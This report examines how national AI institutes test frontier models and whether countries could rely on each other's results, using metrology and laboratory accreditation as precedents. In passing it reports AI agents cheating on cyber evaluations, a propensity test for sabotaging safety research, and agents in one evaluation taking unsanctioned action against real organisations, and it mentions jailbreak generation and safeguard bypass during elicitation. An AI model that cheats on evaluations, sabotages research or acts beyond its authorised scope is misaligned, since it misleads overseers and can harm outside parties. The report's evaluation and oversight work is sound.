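# Building National Capacity to Evaluate Advanced AI Across Many Countries

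## How governments test advanced AI models

Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI. These bodies work mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time. Their main tool is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Their official names refer to safety, security or standards, depending on the country and the year, so this report calls them all "AI institutes". Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which their institutes compare methods.

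Governments have two reasons to test AI models themselves rather than rely on the results that companies publish. Companies have a stake in the results, and governments can draw on information about threats that companies do not see. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2024, makes both points. The institute also thought the science of evaluation was too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

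### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could attack computer networks. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A tester first has to choose a risk. The institute's priorities in 2024 were misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. For each risk, it tries to draw up a risk model, which sets out how an ability could lead to harm, who might cause that harm, and what barriers they face today. If the risk model describes an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations. Network members have not agreed that every evaluation needs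 a risk model, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists the matter as open.

A risk is too vague to score, so the tester then defines what to measure. For Mythos Preview, the institute used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These challenges test one skill at a time. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Ideally, the institute designs the tests and drafts the report before the model arrives, because the company's release date may leave little time afterwards.

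Testers then need access to the model. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so the US institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), needed no agreement with the Chinese company Z.ai to assess its open-weight GLM-5.2 in 2026. (CAISSI is part of NIST, the US measurement standards agency, and "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and testers reach it through a software connection on terms the developer accepts. Pre-deployment access means they can use the model before the public can.

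A model may fail a task that it could do with better instructions or tools, so testers try to bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model a little further, get round its safeguards, or build a "scaffold" of software that lets it use tools and act in a loop. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later report. The Network's guidance to outside testers, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), describes this as one of the most common serious mistakes and recommends keeping the two sets of tasks separate. Scores also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use. The UK institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, and performance was still rising at that limit, so the published score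 is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Running the tasks is largely automatic, and the institute reserves slower methods for models that seem to need them. Its 2024 plan had three tiers. The first was automated testing, which would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggested a jump in a worrying ability, the institute would spend another week or two on hand-tuned elicitation and some probing by experts. A large jump would lead to several weeks of full expert testing, possibly with human participants.

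Cyber tasks are easy to grade because the model either captures the flag or does not. Advice on a laboratory procedure has no such marker, so experts write a rubric, a judge model (a language model used as a grader) applies it, and the testers compare its marks with those of human experts. Somebody should also read the transcripts to check for cheating. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

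Finally, the tester reports its results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

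Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the attempts are independent, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Another country relying on this result would need to know about this uncertainty, the token budget, and the absence of defenders.

How much testers should publish is still debated. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute asks testers to share enough information for others to understand and trust a result. It would withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards, although another institute would need these, among other things, to repeat the test.

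### Capability, safeguards, behaviour, and the system around the model

The Mythos Preview exercise was a capability test, which measures what a model can do when someone directs it to. A safeguard test measures how well a developer's protections withstand attempts to bypass them. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated method for generating attacks on the best-defended systems. These attacks are called "universal jailbreaks" because each one works across many requests. A behaviour test, or propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do without being directed to. The institute ran one on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research it was supposed to assist.

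A capability test cannot replace a safeguard test, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer for public use than a weaker model with poor ones. Safeguards matter less on an open-weight model because users can retrain it. Capability scores also do not measure how much a model would help a particular person, so testers run human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only a search engine. These studies are slow and hard to design, and their methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance for public comment in November.

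Testers also distinguish the model from the system, because a good score for the model does not show whether the system is fit for use. The model is the trained core, and the system is the product built around it, including filters, document search, tools and memory. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented facts: a model on its own might make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might process the wrong refund.

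Countries could plausibly share capability tests. Everyone who uses a frontier model gets more or less the same model, so one country's test is informative for the rest. Systems built on these models differ by sector, law and language, and Network members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages. Countries would probably have to do more of the testing of systems and safeguards at home.

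### What a national tester needs

The UK institute wants much more than ordinary customer access. It asks for both the release version of the model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, talk to the company's own testers, and have a guarantee that the company does not log the institute's test questions.

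The computing power available for a test affects its result as well as its speed. The institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A tester with little computing power would in effect be measuring a weaker model.

Testing also requires domain experts and engineers. The experts write the tasks and rubrics, probe models by hand, and supply the human scores needed to interpret results. The engineers build the scaffolds and the sealed environments, or sandboxes, in which agents run. The UK institute has reduced this work somewhat by releasing Inspect, its free framework for running evaluations. France's institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision a test would inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

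Secure facilities protect unreleased models and information about how to cause harm. The UK institute restricts access to named staff and uses code names for companies and exercises. It gained another reason for care in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted an attack through software that others rely on. A person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute has since tightened its security and says that work remains. A new institute would face the same risk with less experience.

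Lastly, a tester needs some basis for requesting access to a model. The UK and US institutes depend on voluntary agreements, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's pre-release tests in September 2026. As a regulator, the European Union's AI Office can demand information from companies and impose sanctions.

### The institutes and their Network

Before November 2023, companies briefed officials on the risks of their own models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). That month the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute there, and the US announced its own. Japan, Singapore and Canada followed within months.

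At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a network of such bodies, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Ten members formally founded the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had joined since Seoul, and Germany and Italy were now members only through the EU.

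The names have since moved away from safety. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by June the US body had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, around the time of a 29 September executive order that introduced "super intelligence" into federal usage. The Network, previously the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator.

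The narrower purpose may have made cooperation easier, since governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to count successes in a test. But governments still pursue national aims. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US institute participates partly to promote practices that reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

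The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten members. Neither China nor India is among them, although the Network planned to meet at the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. India plans its own AI Safety Institute, which its Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes as a hub that universities and companies would join. China has founded a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, with 29 participating countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) notes that India did not join that organisation either. The organisation's stated purpose is dialogue and cooperation on governance, not testing models. Network members can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but no Chinese institute takes part in their joint work or checks their findings.

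### Running, checking and accepting

The question is whether many countries' institutions can share the work of evaluating frontier models, so that one country can rely on another's results. "Spreading capacity" can mean three things. Suppose Kenya's government wants to know whether a model like Mythos Preview endangers its banks. It could run the test itself, which would take all the inputs above, including Anthropic's consent and a simulated network that resembles a Kenyan bank's. It could check the British test by searching the code and transcripts for cheating and grading errors, and perhaps repeating a few runs. A small team of good engineers might manage that if the UK would share material it normally keeps private. Or Kenya could accept the British result and act on it, which requires almost no technical staff but some reason to trust the British institute's competence and independence.

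Ten institutes might all run tests but not accept each other's results, so companies would face the same questions ten times. Or nine might accept whatever the tenth reports, with nobody able to catch its mistakes. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries might one day divide the work by region or subject. Each country would then have to accept results in fields where it cannot run tests, which would be rash unless somebody could check them.

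Five kinds of evidence bear on whether such an arrangement could work. Measurement institutes, accredited laboratories and safety regulators in older fields have had to decide when to trust foreign results, though they mostly test things that change more slowly than AI models. Joint tests and attempts to reproduce results show directly how far AI institutes agree. Records of money, staff and control help show who could run a serious test and who could influence its findings, while records of access show whom companies have given access so far. Arguments about institutional design are the fifth kind, and they matter more where nobody has yet tried what is proposed.

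## The history of national measurement institutes

Physical measurement has perhaps the longest record of countries relying on each other's tests. By the 1870s, scientists and surveyors who worked across borders had found that national copies of the metre differed, and in May 1875 seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris. They agreed to fund a shared laboratory at Sèvres, called the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). A committee of experts, the CIPM, supervises it. In 1889 the member states drew lots for numbered copies of a new platinum-iridium metre bar and kilogram. Each country could then keep its own standard and send it back to Sèvres for checking.

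The electrical industry grew quickly in the 1880s and needed agreed units of current and resistance, as well as instruments that buyers could trust. Germany founded the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in Berlin in 1887, after a campaign by the industrialist Werner von Siemens, who gave land for it. British scientists and manufacturers cited the German laboratory when they pressed for one of their own, and Britain founded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1900. American instrument makers were still sending equipment abroad for calibration, often to Germany, when Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901.

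These countries wanted their own laboratories because depending on another country's was slow and commercially awkward. But they kept a common reference at Sèvres, so their measurements stayed consistent as national capacity grew.

### Why countries began to accept each other's results

Countries that shared the same metre did not necessarily accept each other's certificates. According to *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015), a history published by BIPM, the shared system had established that countries agreed on basic units such as the metre and kilogram, but there was less confidence in other quantities that industry needed, such as pressure and force. Many US regulators insisted that instruments be "traceable to NIST", even if the manufacturer was on another continent. This was slow and expensive for foreign manufacturers, and it overloaded NIST with requests from abroad.

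From the early 1980s, the larger trading nations made bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing standards. CIPM noticed the trend in 1983 but was reluctant to intervene in what looked like business between pairs of governments. Still, it worried that the agreements would multiply and that small countries traded too little to get one. The number of agreements needed to cover every pair of countries rises quickly, from 45 for ten countries to 703 for 38.

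Two other developments led CIPM to a decision. European countries had begun to accredit calibration and testing laboratories, and the accreditors needed to know which national institutes' claims they could trust. Regional groups of institutes had also started to run their own comparisons, which were not linked to the global ones. In 1997 and again in 1998, the directors of the national institutes went through a draft arrangement line by line. Henson recalls that many institutes were not used to having foreign peers review their work and that some had no formal quality system. Directors from 38 states and two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement in October 1999.

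CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) is a technical agreement among the directors of national metrology institutes, the bodies that keep each country's measurement standards. It is not a treaty, creates no legal obligations and does not bind regulators. The institute that makes a measurement remains wholly responsible for it. An institute can join in part, recognising the others' standards without accepting their certificates.

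Regulators and companies have nevertheless relied on the arrangement. Henson describes a Korean manufacturer that was building two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia, with about 10,000 measuring instruments subject to Russian state control. Because both countries' institutes belonged to the arrangement, the Russian institute allowed calibration in Korea, which saved $16 million. A similar project for a US customer saved $11 million. These figures come from Korea's institute, which has an interest in showing that the arrangement is worthwhile, but they suggest why exporters would support it.

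### Traceability

Suppose a factory sends its oven thermometer to a calibration laboratory, which compares it with a better thermometer. The laboratory has checked that thermometer against the national institute's standard, which the institute can relate to the kelvin. The factory's reading is then traceable, meaning that a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. Each link adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory responsible must estimate and record.

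Under the rules in BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), a national institute can realise a unit directly, using a method that the relevant expert committee has approved, or take the unit from BIPM or another institute whose capability the members have accepted. A small country can therefore offer traceable measurements in many fields while running primary standards in few or none.

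All this depends on measurement uncertainty, a range that should contain the true value with a stated confidence. Institutes calculate it from a common guide, but the skill is surprisingly hard to spread. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found a general lack of training among the people who need it, even though it looked mainly at Europe, where national institutes already teach dozens of courses on the subject.

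### What the arrangement rests on

Traceability connects a result to a unit, but a foreign government still needs evidence that the institute at the top of the chain is competent. The arrangement provides this evidence in three ways.

The technical basis is the key comparison, in which institutes measure the same thing and publish how far each result is from a reference value. An expert committee for each field chooses comparisons that test the field's main techniques. Institutes offer far too many measurement services to compare them all, so members also have to judge how much they can infer about related services from a good result in one comparison.

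An institute might take more care over a comparison that everyone will read than over its routine work, so members also review each other's quality systems, the procedures that govern routine work. Peers from the institute's region do this, with or without the help of an accreditation body, and must carry out a full review at least every five years.

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps a public database of the measurements each national institute can make. An institute declares a quantity, a range and an uncertainty, and experts from its own region and then from other regions review the claim before BIPM publishes it. The claim has to describe a service that customers can ordinarily buy, so an institute cannot list the best result it ever achieved. Members therefore recognise particular measurements and do not have to decide whether an institute is trustworthy in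 general.

### The arithmetic of a key comparison

Each institute i reports a result xᵢ and a standard uncertainty uᵢ, which is roughly one standard deviation. A simple average would give a careful measurement and a rough one the same influence. Krystek and Bosse (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons*, reject it for that reason. When the institutes have all measured one stable object independently, their method reduces to weighting each result by 1/u²:

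x_ref = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/uᵢ²)

The standard uncertainty of this reference value is u_ref = 1/√Σ(1/uᵢ²). An institute's degree of equivalence is its deviation from the reference, together with the uncertainty of that deviation:

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2√(uᵢ² − u_ref²)

U is the expanded uncertainty, and the factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence. The minus sign may look odd, since uncertainties usually add. It is there because each institute's own result has already pulled the reference towards it. If the deviation is no larger than U, the institute agrees with the reference. (Accreditation bodies use similar scores to check ordinary laboratories.)

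Suppose institutes A, B and C report 10.2, 10.0 and 9.7. A and B each claim a standard uncertainty of 0.1, and C claims 0.2. The weights are 100, 100 and 25, so the reference is (1,020 + 1,000 + 242.5) ÷ 225 = 10.056, and u_ref is 0.067. All three agree with the reference, although A only just does.

If C had reported the same 9.7 but claimed an uncertainty of 0.1, the three weights would be equal, the reference would drop to 9.967, and C would fail.

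| Institute | Result | d and U if C claims 0.2 | Agrees? | d and U if C claims 0.1 | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | +0.144, U = 0.149 | Yes | +0.233, U = 0.163 | No |
| B | 10.0 | −0.056, U = 0.149 | Yes | +0.033, U = 0.163 | Yes |
| C | 9.7 | −0.356, U = 0.377 | Yes | −0.267, U = 0.163 | No |

A also fails, although its work has not changed. By claiming a smaller uncertainty, C has raised its share of the total weight from a ninth to a third and moved the reference value away from A's result. One weakness of the weighted average is that overconfident institutes gain influence.

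Krystek and Bosse therefore also check whether the results are consistent as a set. When three institutes measure one object, the sum of d²/u² should be about 2 if all three have stated their uncertainties correctly. In this example, the sum is 5.6 if C claims an uncertainty of 0.2, which is high but could be chance. If C claims 0.1, the sum is 12.7, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 500 comparisons. If the committee traced the problem to C and recalculated the reference value from A and B, the new value would be 10.1 and only C would fail.

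C's measurement was equally far off in both versions, but C lost its standing only when it understated its uncertainty. CIPM's rules for real comparisons work in much the same way. If an institute has a significant deviation that can't be resolved, it is recorded in the database, and the institute must either withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty. A laboratory with modest capabilities can therefore earn recognition, provided its customers don't need high precision.

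### How small institutes join in

Global key comparisons are normally for the most experienced laboratories. Including every institute would also be impractical, because a travelling standard would take years to visit them all in turn. Regional organisations run comparisons for the other institutes, and a few institutes take part at both levels to link them.

Suppose A also joins a regional comparison of a different object, and a small institute, D, gets a result 0.3 below A's. A was 0.144 above the global reference. If A's error is the same both times, D is about 0.156 below the global reference (0.144 − 0.3 = −0.156), even though D never measured the object used in the global comparison. Linking the comparisons adds some uncertainty, which is smaller when more institutes take part in both and when they measure well. D's result then has the same status under the arrangement as a result from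 the global comparison.

Krystek and Bosse also show how to analyse both comparisons together, so that neither has to take precedence. The comparisons still need shared participants. A region with no institute good enough to join the global comparison would have no link of its own.

### Growth, workload and uneven capacity

On 30 November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* page listed 262 participating institutes and organisations, 26,436 accepted capabilities, 1,292 key comparisons, and 786 supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons don't.

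The directors had expected a lot of work only in the early years, but it continued as the system expanded into new fields such as chemistry, new members wanted to prove themselves, and old comparisons needed repeating. Henson reports that a few major institutes did a disproportionate share of leading comparisons and reviewing claims. By 2013 the directors were asking for a review.

CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) called for the total effort to stop rising and for more institutes to share it. It suggested that no more than about three institutes per region join a global comparison if the object has to travel from one to the next. It also suggested that experts spend less time on low-risk claims and that experienced institutes mentor newer ones, and it told institutes to stop treating the number of listed capabilities as a measure of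 success. Henson and Guliyeva, who both work for BIPM, report in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* that the members had carried out most of the recommendations by the end of 2018 and that a new database sped up reviews from October 2019. They describe the evaluation of the changes as largely qualitative.

Delays have continued, and *JCRB Report* (Yamazawa, 2025) lists comparisons that were still unfinished after more than five years. For one European comparison, institutes took measurements from 2013 to 2021, and the report was still a draft in 2025. In October 2024, Yamazawa's office asked about overdue comparisons and learned that members had abandoned seven. Some regional organisations also lose their right to review a claim because they do not answer in time.

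The committee for chemistry and biology, CCQM (2026), has different problems. Nine in ten claims from the Asia-Pacific region fail their initial review, apparently because the institutes do not understand what evidence the reviewers want. The database also contains 1,492 chemistry and biology claims from before 2015, and the committee has no formal way to make institutes update them. This matters to anyone who hopes to copy the system, because an accepted result can still look valid after its evidence has aged.

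Capacity is also very uneven. Henson's regional breakdown from March 2015 is old, but the gaps are large:

| Region | Accepted capabilities | Share of total | Regional key comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (EURAMET) | 10,737 | 45% | 147 |
| Asia-Pacific (APMP) | 5,348 | 22% | 127 |
| Americas (SIM) | 4,925 | 21% | 53 |
| Russia and neighbours (COOMET) | 2,264 | 9% | 42 |
| Africa (AFRIMETS) | 446 | 2% | 4 |

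International organisations held the remaining 1%. In chemistry and biology, African institutes submitted 86 of the 720 new or revised claims in 2025, but only 7 of the 311 that CCQM had received by the end of March 2026.

The counts are only a rough guide, because institutes can describe the same work in one broad entry or several narrow ones. A country with a short list can still get a lot from the arrangement, since an African institute with a handful of accepted capabilities can rely on thousands of European ones. Recognition has spread much further than the ability to run or check the most demanding measurements, and a network of AI institutes could easily develop the same way.

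### How far the comparison with AI holds

This history shows what rival states managed to build, how long it took and what they needed in place beforehand. But it is a single successful case, and some of the conditions that made it succeed may be missing for AI, so we cannot conclude that a similar arrangement would work.

Metrology offers an encouraging political precedent. China's national institute led one of the comparisons whose final reports BIPM published on 30 November 2026, while no Chinese body belongs to the Network of AI institutes. Metrologists have also kept reviews going since European members refused to examine claims from Russia and Belarus. The refusal affected 70 chemistry and biology claims in 2025, but CCQM found other reviewers and reported no serious disruption. Cooperation is probably easier in metrology because a certificate for a gas mixture reveals few secrets.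 A detailed test of an AI model's ability to attack networks would be much more sensitive.

The technical precedent is weaker, partly because AI evaluation has no unit like the kelvin. A success rate on one set of hacking tasks does not convert into a success rate on another. CIPM's text allows for some difficulty of this kind, since chemists cannot always relate their results to SI units. In exceptional cases, a committee can omit the reference value and report only how far each pair of institutes differs. AI institutes could also compare their results in pairs, which would show whether they agreed on a particular test but not whether the test measured anything important.

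An honestly stated uncertainty could also be too wide to be useful. Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If another institute ran the same test and got 6 out of 10, the difference of 0.3 would be well within its expanded uncertainty of about 0.42. The two results would formally agree, but a bank would surely care whether the true rate was 30% or 60%. A tester would need about 84 attempts to bring the standard uncertainty down to 0.05 at a success rate of 30%. With the UK's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could use up to 8.4 billion tokens. Even then, the standard uncertainty would cover only chance variation, not differences in prompts, tools and grading, which are harder to estimate.

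Krystek and Bosse assume that a travelling standard, the object that the institutes measure in turn, stays the same throughout the comparison. An open-weight model meets this assumption better than a metal artefact does, because every institute can have an identical copy at once and the copies do not wear out. However, the developer of a closed model can change it or refuse access to it. Metrologists never had to design around a private company's consent, because nobody owns the kilogram.

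Open-weight models might also help with this problem. If a small institute matched the UK's results on an open-weight model, other countries would have some reason to believe its results on a closed one, much as A's participation in both comparisons provided a link for D. This assumes that the institute's errors are similar on both models, which is a strong assumption if the closed model needs different tools or has safeguards that the open one lacks.

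The difference in pace between metrology and AI may be the hardest to overcome. Some of CCQM's working groups plan comparisons 10 to 20 years ahead, and the group for gases lets a comparison support claims for 15 years. In about a year, AI models went from solving none of the UK institute's expert-level hacking challenges to solving most of them. If AI institutes followed a metrology timetable, they would often publish comparisons of models that developers had already replaced. Automated tests would shorten the measurements, but metrology's delays also come from writing reports, answering reviewers and waiting for volunteers.

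The metrologists also had a head start. CIPM wrote in 1999 that the purpose of the mutual recognition arrangement was to extend confidence that largely existed already. The provisional results drew on comparisons going back to about 1988, and the transition lasted until the end of 2003, or 2005 for chemistry. The oldest AI institutes date from November 2023. They are unlikely to be ready to accept each other's results on a similar basis, but they could follow the same order, comparing results first and recognising them later.

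### What metrology institutes now do on AI

Some metrology institutes already take part in government testing of advanced AI. NIST houses the US institute for this testing, and LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, is one of the bodies that make up the French one. At a BIPM workshop for directors of national metrology institutes, LNE's Agnès Delaborde spoke about using metrology to improve control of generative AI. According to BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*, she covered bias, uncertainty and the certification of models.

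The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) sets out its plans in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, where it offers testing services, reference datasets and methods for estimating uncertainty. It acknowledges that national metrology institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that their thoroughness makes them slow. NPL thinks that they should leave the continuing certification of AI products to others, and that most lack the expertise to study AI's effects on society.

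Most of NPL's projects concern AI as a part of measurement or medical equipment, such as software that reads heart traces or mammograms. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermometer for very high temperatures that drifts with use and contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. A machine-learning model detects when the metal starts to melt, which allows the thermometer to recalibrate itself, and gives an uncertainty with its output. This work is useful, but it relies on a physical constant, and testers of frontier models have no equivalent. NPL's experience with uncertainty would probably transfer better than its reference standards.

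BIPM hosts a task group on safe and trustworthy AI, which met four times between November 2025 and June 2026. An earlier member list, in BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI*, included both NIST and China's national institute, so the group may be one of the few places where American and Chinese measurement experts discuss AI testing. Its tasks include developing a common vocabulary, contact with AI safety bodies, and guidance on traceability, uncertainty and bias, according to BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*. In April 2026 the group was about to publish an overview of AI regulation, according to *Examples of international activities* (2026) from OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology. The group's terms of reference do not include running a comparison of AI tests.

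## Accreditation of testing laboratories and its first uses for AI

Key comparisons check national metrology institutes, of which there are only a few hundred. Ordinary laboratories that check food, steel or blood do most of the tests that matter for trade and safety, and foreign governments could never inspect them all. Governments rely instead on accreditation, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent for specified tests. In 2026 Singapore began to accredit firms that test AI systems.

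### The chain of trust

Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi tests green beans for pesticide residues before an exporter ships them to Germany. Kenya's accreditation body has sent assessors to read the laboratory's procedures, question its staff and watch them work. Accreditors from other countries have examined the Kenyan body, partly by watching it assess laboratories. Germany's accreditation body has gone through the same examination and treats a Kenyan accreditation as equal to one of its own. A German buyer who has never heard of the laboratory can therefore rely on its test report.

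ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards, have written a standard for each link in this chain. The one for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). A laboratory must document what knowledge each job needs and make sure its staff have it. It must validate its methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its results and keep checking that they are valid. Its equipment includes software and reference data, which would presumably cover an AI tester's scaffolds and question sets. The laboratory must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including any from its owners or finances.

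An accredited laboratory must keep what it learns from a test confidential unless the customer agrees otherwise, and must tell the customer in advance what it intends to publish. This could be awkward for an AI institute that wants to publish worrying results about an unreleased model, because it would need to agree on publication with the company before testing starts.

Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017). They must be independent of the laboratories and their clients. They assess each laboratory regularly and can suspend, reduce or withdraw an accreditation. Their authority usually comes from government.

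Every accreditation has a scope, which lists the activities it covers. A laboratory may claim to meet ISO/IEC 17025 only for those activities, because competence in one test may not carry over to another. For example, a laboratory with a sound method for measuring nitrogen in water would have to validate the method again before using it on human blood serum. Similarly, a firm that is good at catching invented facts in a customer-service chatbot may not know how to test whether a model can attack a computer network.

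AI testing methods change every few months, so a fixed list of accredited methods would be a problem. Accreditors can instead grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change its methods as long as it stays within the competence the accreditor has confirmed.

### Proficiency tests and their two scores

Assessors look mainly at how a laboratory works, while a proficiency test checks its results. The organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and scores their results against an assigned value. The standard for organisers, ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), covers the statistical design, the choice of assigned value, and checks that the samples are alike and stable. Key comparisons do not usually count as proficiency tests, because participants must establish their competence beforehand.

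Organisers commonly use one of two scores. The z score is

z = (x − x_pt) ÷ σ_pt

where x is the laboratory's result, x_pt is the assigned value, and σ_pt is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses, often to reflect how much error users can tolerate. A score from −2 to 2 is acceptable. A score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning.

The E_n score also takes account of the uncertainty that the laboratory claims:

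E_n = (x − x_pt) ÷ √(U_lab² + U_pt²)

Here U_lab and U_pt are the expanded uncertainties of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. The laboratory passes if E_n is between −1 and 1. This formula has a plus sign where the formula for key comparisons has a minus sign, because the laboratory's result normally has not influenced the assigned value.

Suppose the assigned value for lead in a water sample is 50 micrograms per litre, with an expanded uncertainty of 3, and σ_pt is 5. A laboratory that reports 58 has a z score of 1.6 and passes. If it claims an expanded uncertainty of 4, its E_n is 8 ÷ √(4² + 3²) = 1.6 and it fails. If it claims 10, its E_n is 0.77 and it passes. The two scores can disagree because the z score measures whether the result is close enough to be useful, while E_n measures whether the laboratory's error is consistent with the stated uncertainties.

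A proficiency test for AI testers would be fairly easy to run on an open-weight model, but the scores would be harder to interpret. For example, an organiser might run a set of hacking tasks 2,000 times and find that the model succeeds in 40% of attempts. If a firm then makes 100 attempts and reports 52%, the expanded uncertainties from chance variation alone are about 2 and 10 percentage points, so E_n is about 1.2 and the firm fails. But the firm may have scored higher because it is better at elicitation, in which case the assigned value is too low. A laboratory that reports too much lead in a water sample could not explain its result this way. Somebody would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the firm had better prompts or a grader that accepted wrong answers.

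### How accreditation became portable

Australia founded the first national accreditation scheme for laboratories, the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA), in 1947. Other countries set up their own over the following decades, and in 1977 accreditors began to meet at the conference that became the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). According to the OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed a global arrangement in 2000, which took effect in January 2001, more than fifty years after the Australian scheme began.

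Signatories to the arrangement published by ILAC (2022) promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own, to accept the resulting test reports on the same basis, and to encourage users in their own economies to do so. They also promise to investigate complaints from other signatories and to lend staff to evaluate those signatories. The arrangement has no legal force, and a regulator can still insist on a second test at home, although ILAC's slogan was "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

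The arrangement has nevertheless grown large. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* counts 121 signatories from 122 economies in October 2025, and these signatories had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories. The arrangement has also expanded slowly to cover new activities. According to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*, it added inspection bodies in 2012 and organisers of proficiency tests in 2019.

ILAC dealt mainly with laboratories and inspectors, while a sister organisation, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), dealt with certifiers. The two merged as planned on 1 January 2026. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has one recognition arrangement in place of two. Existing accreditations remain valid, and regional groups still support the peer evaluations. The organisation has called itself Global ACI since April and brings together accreditors and other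 stakeholders from 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The merger changes little for laboratories, but anyone who wants AI accreditation to be recognised across borders now needs to persuade only one organisation.

### Does accreditation make results more accurate?

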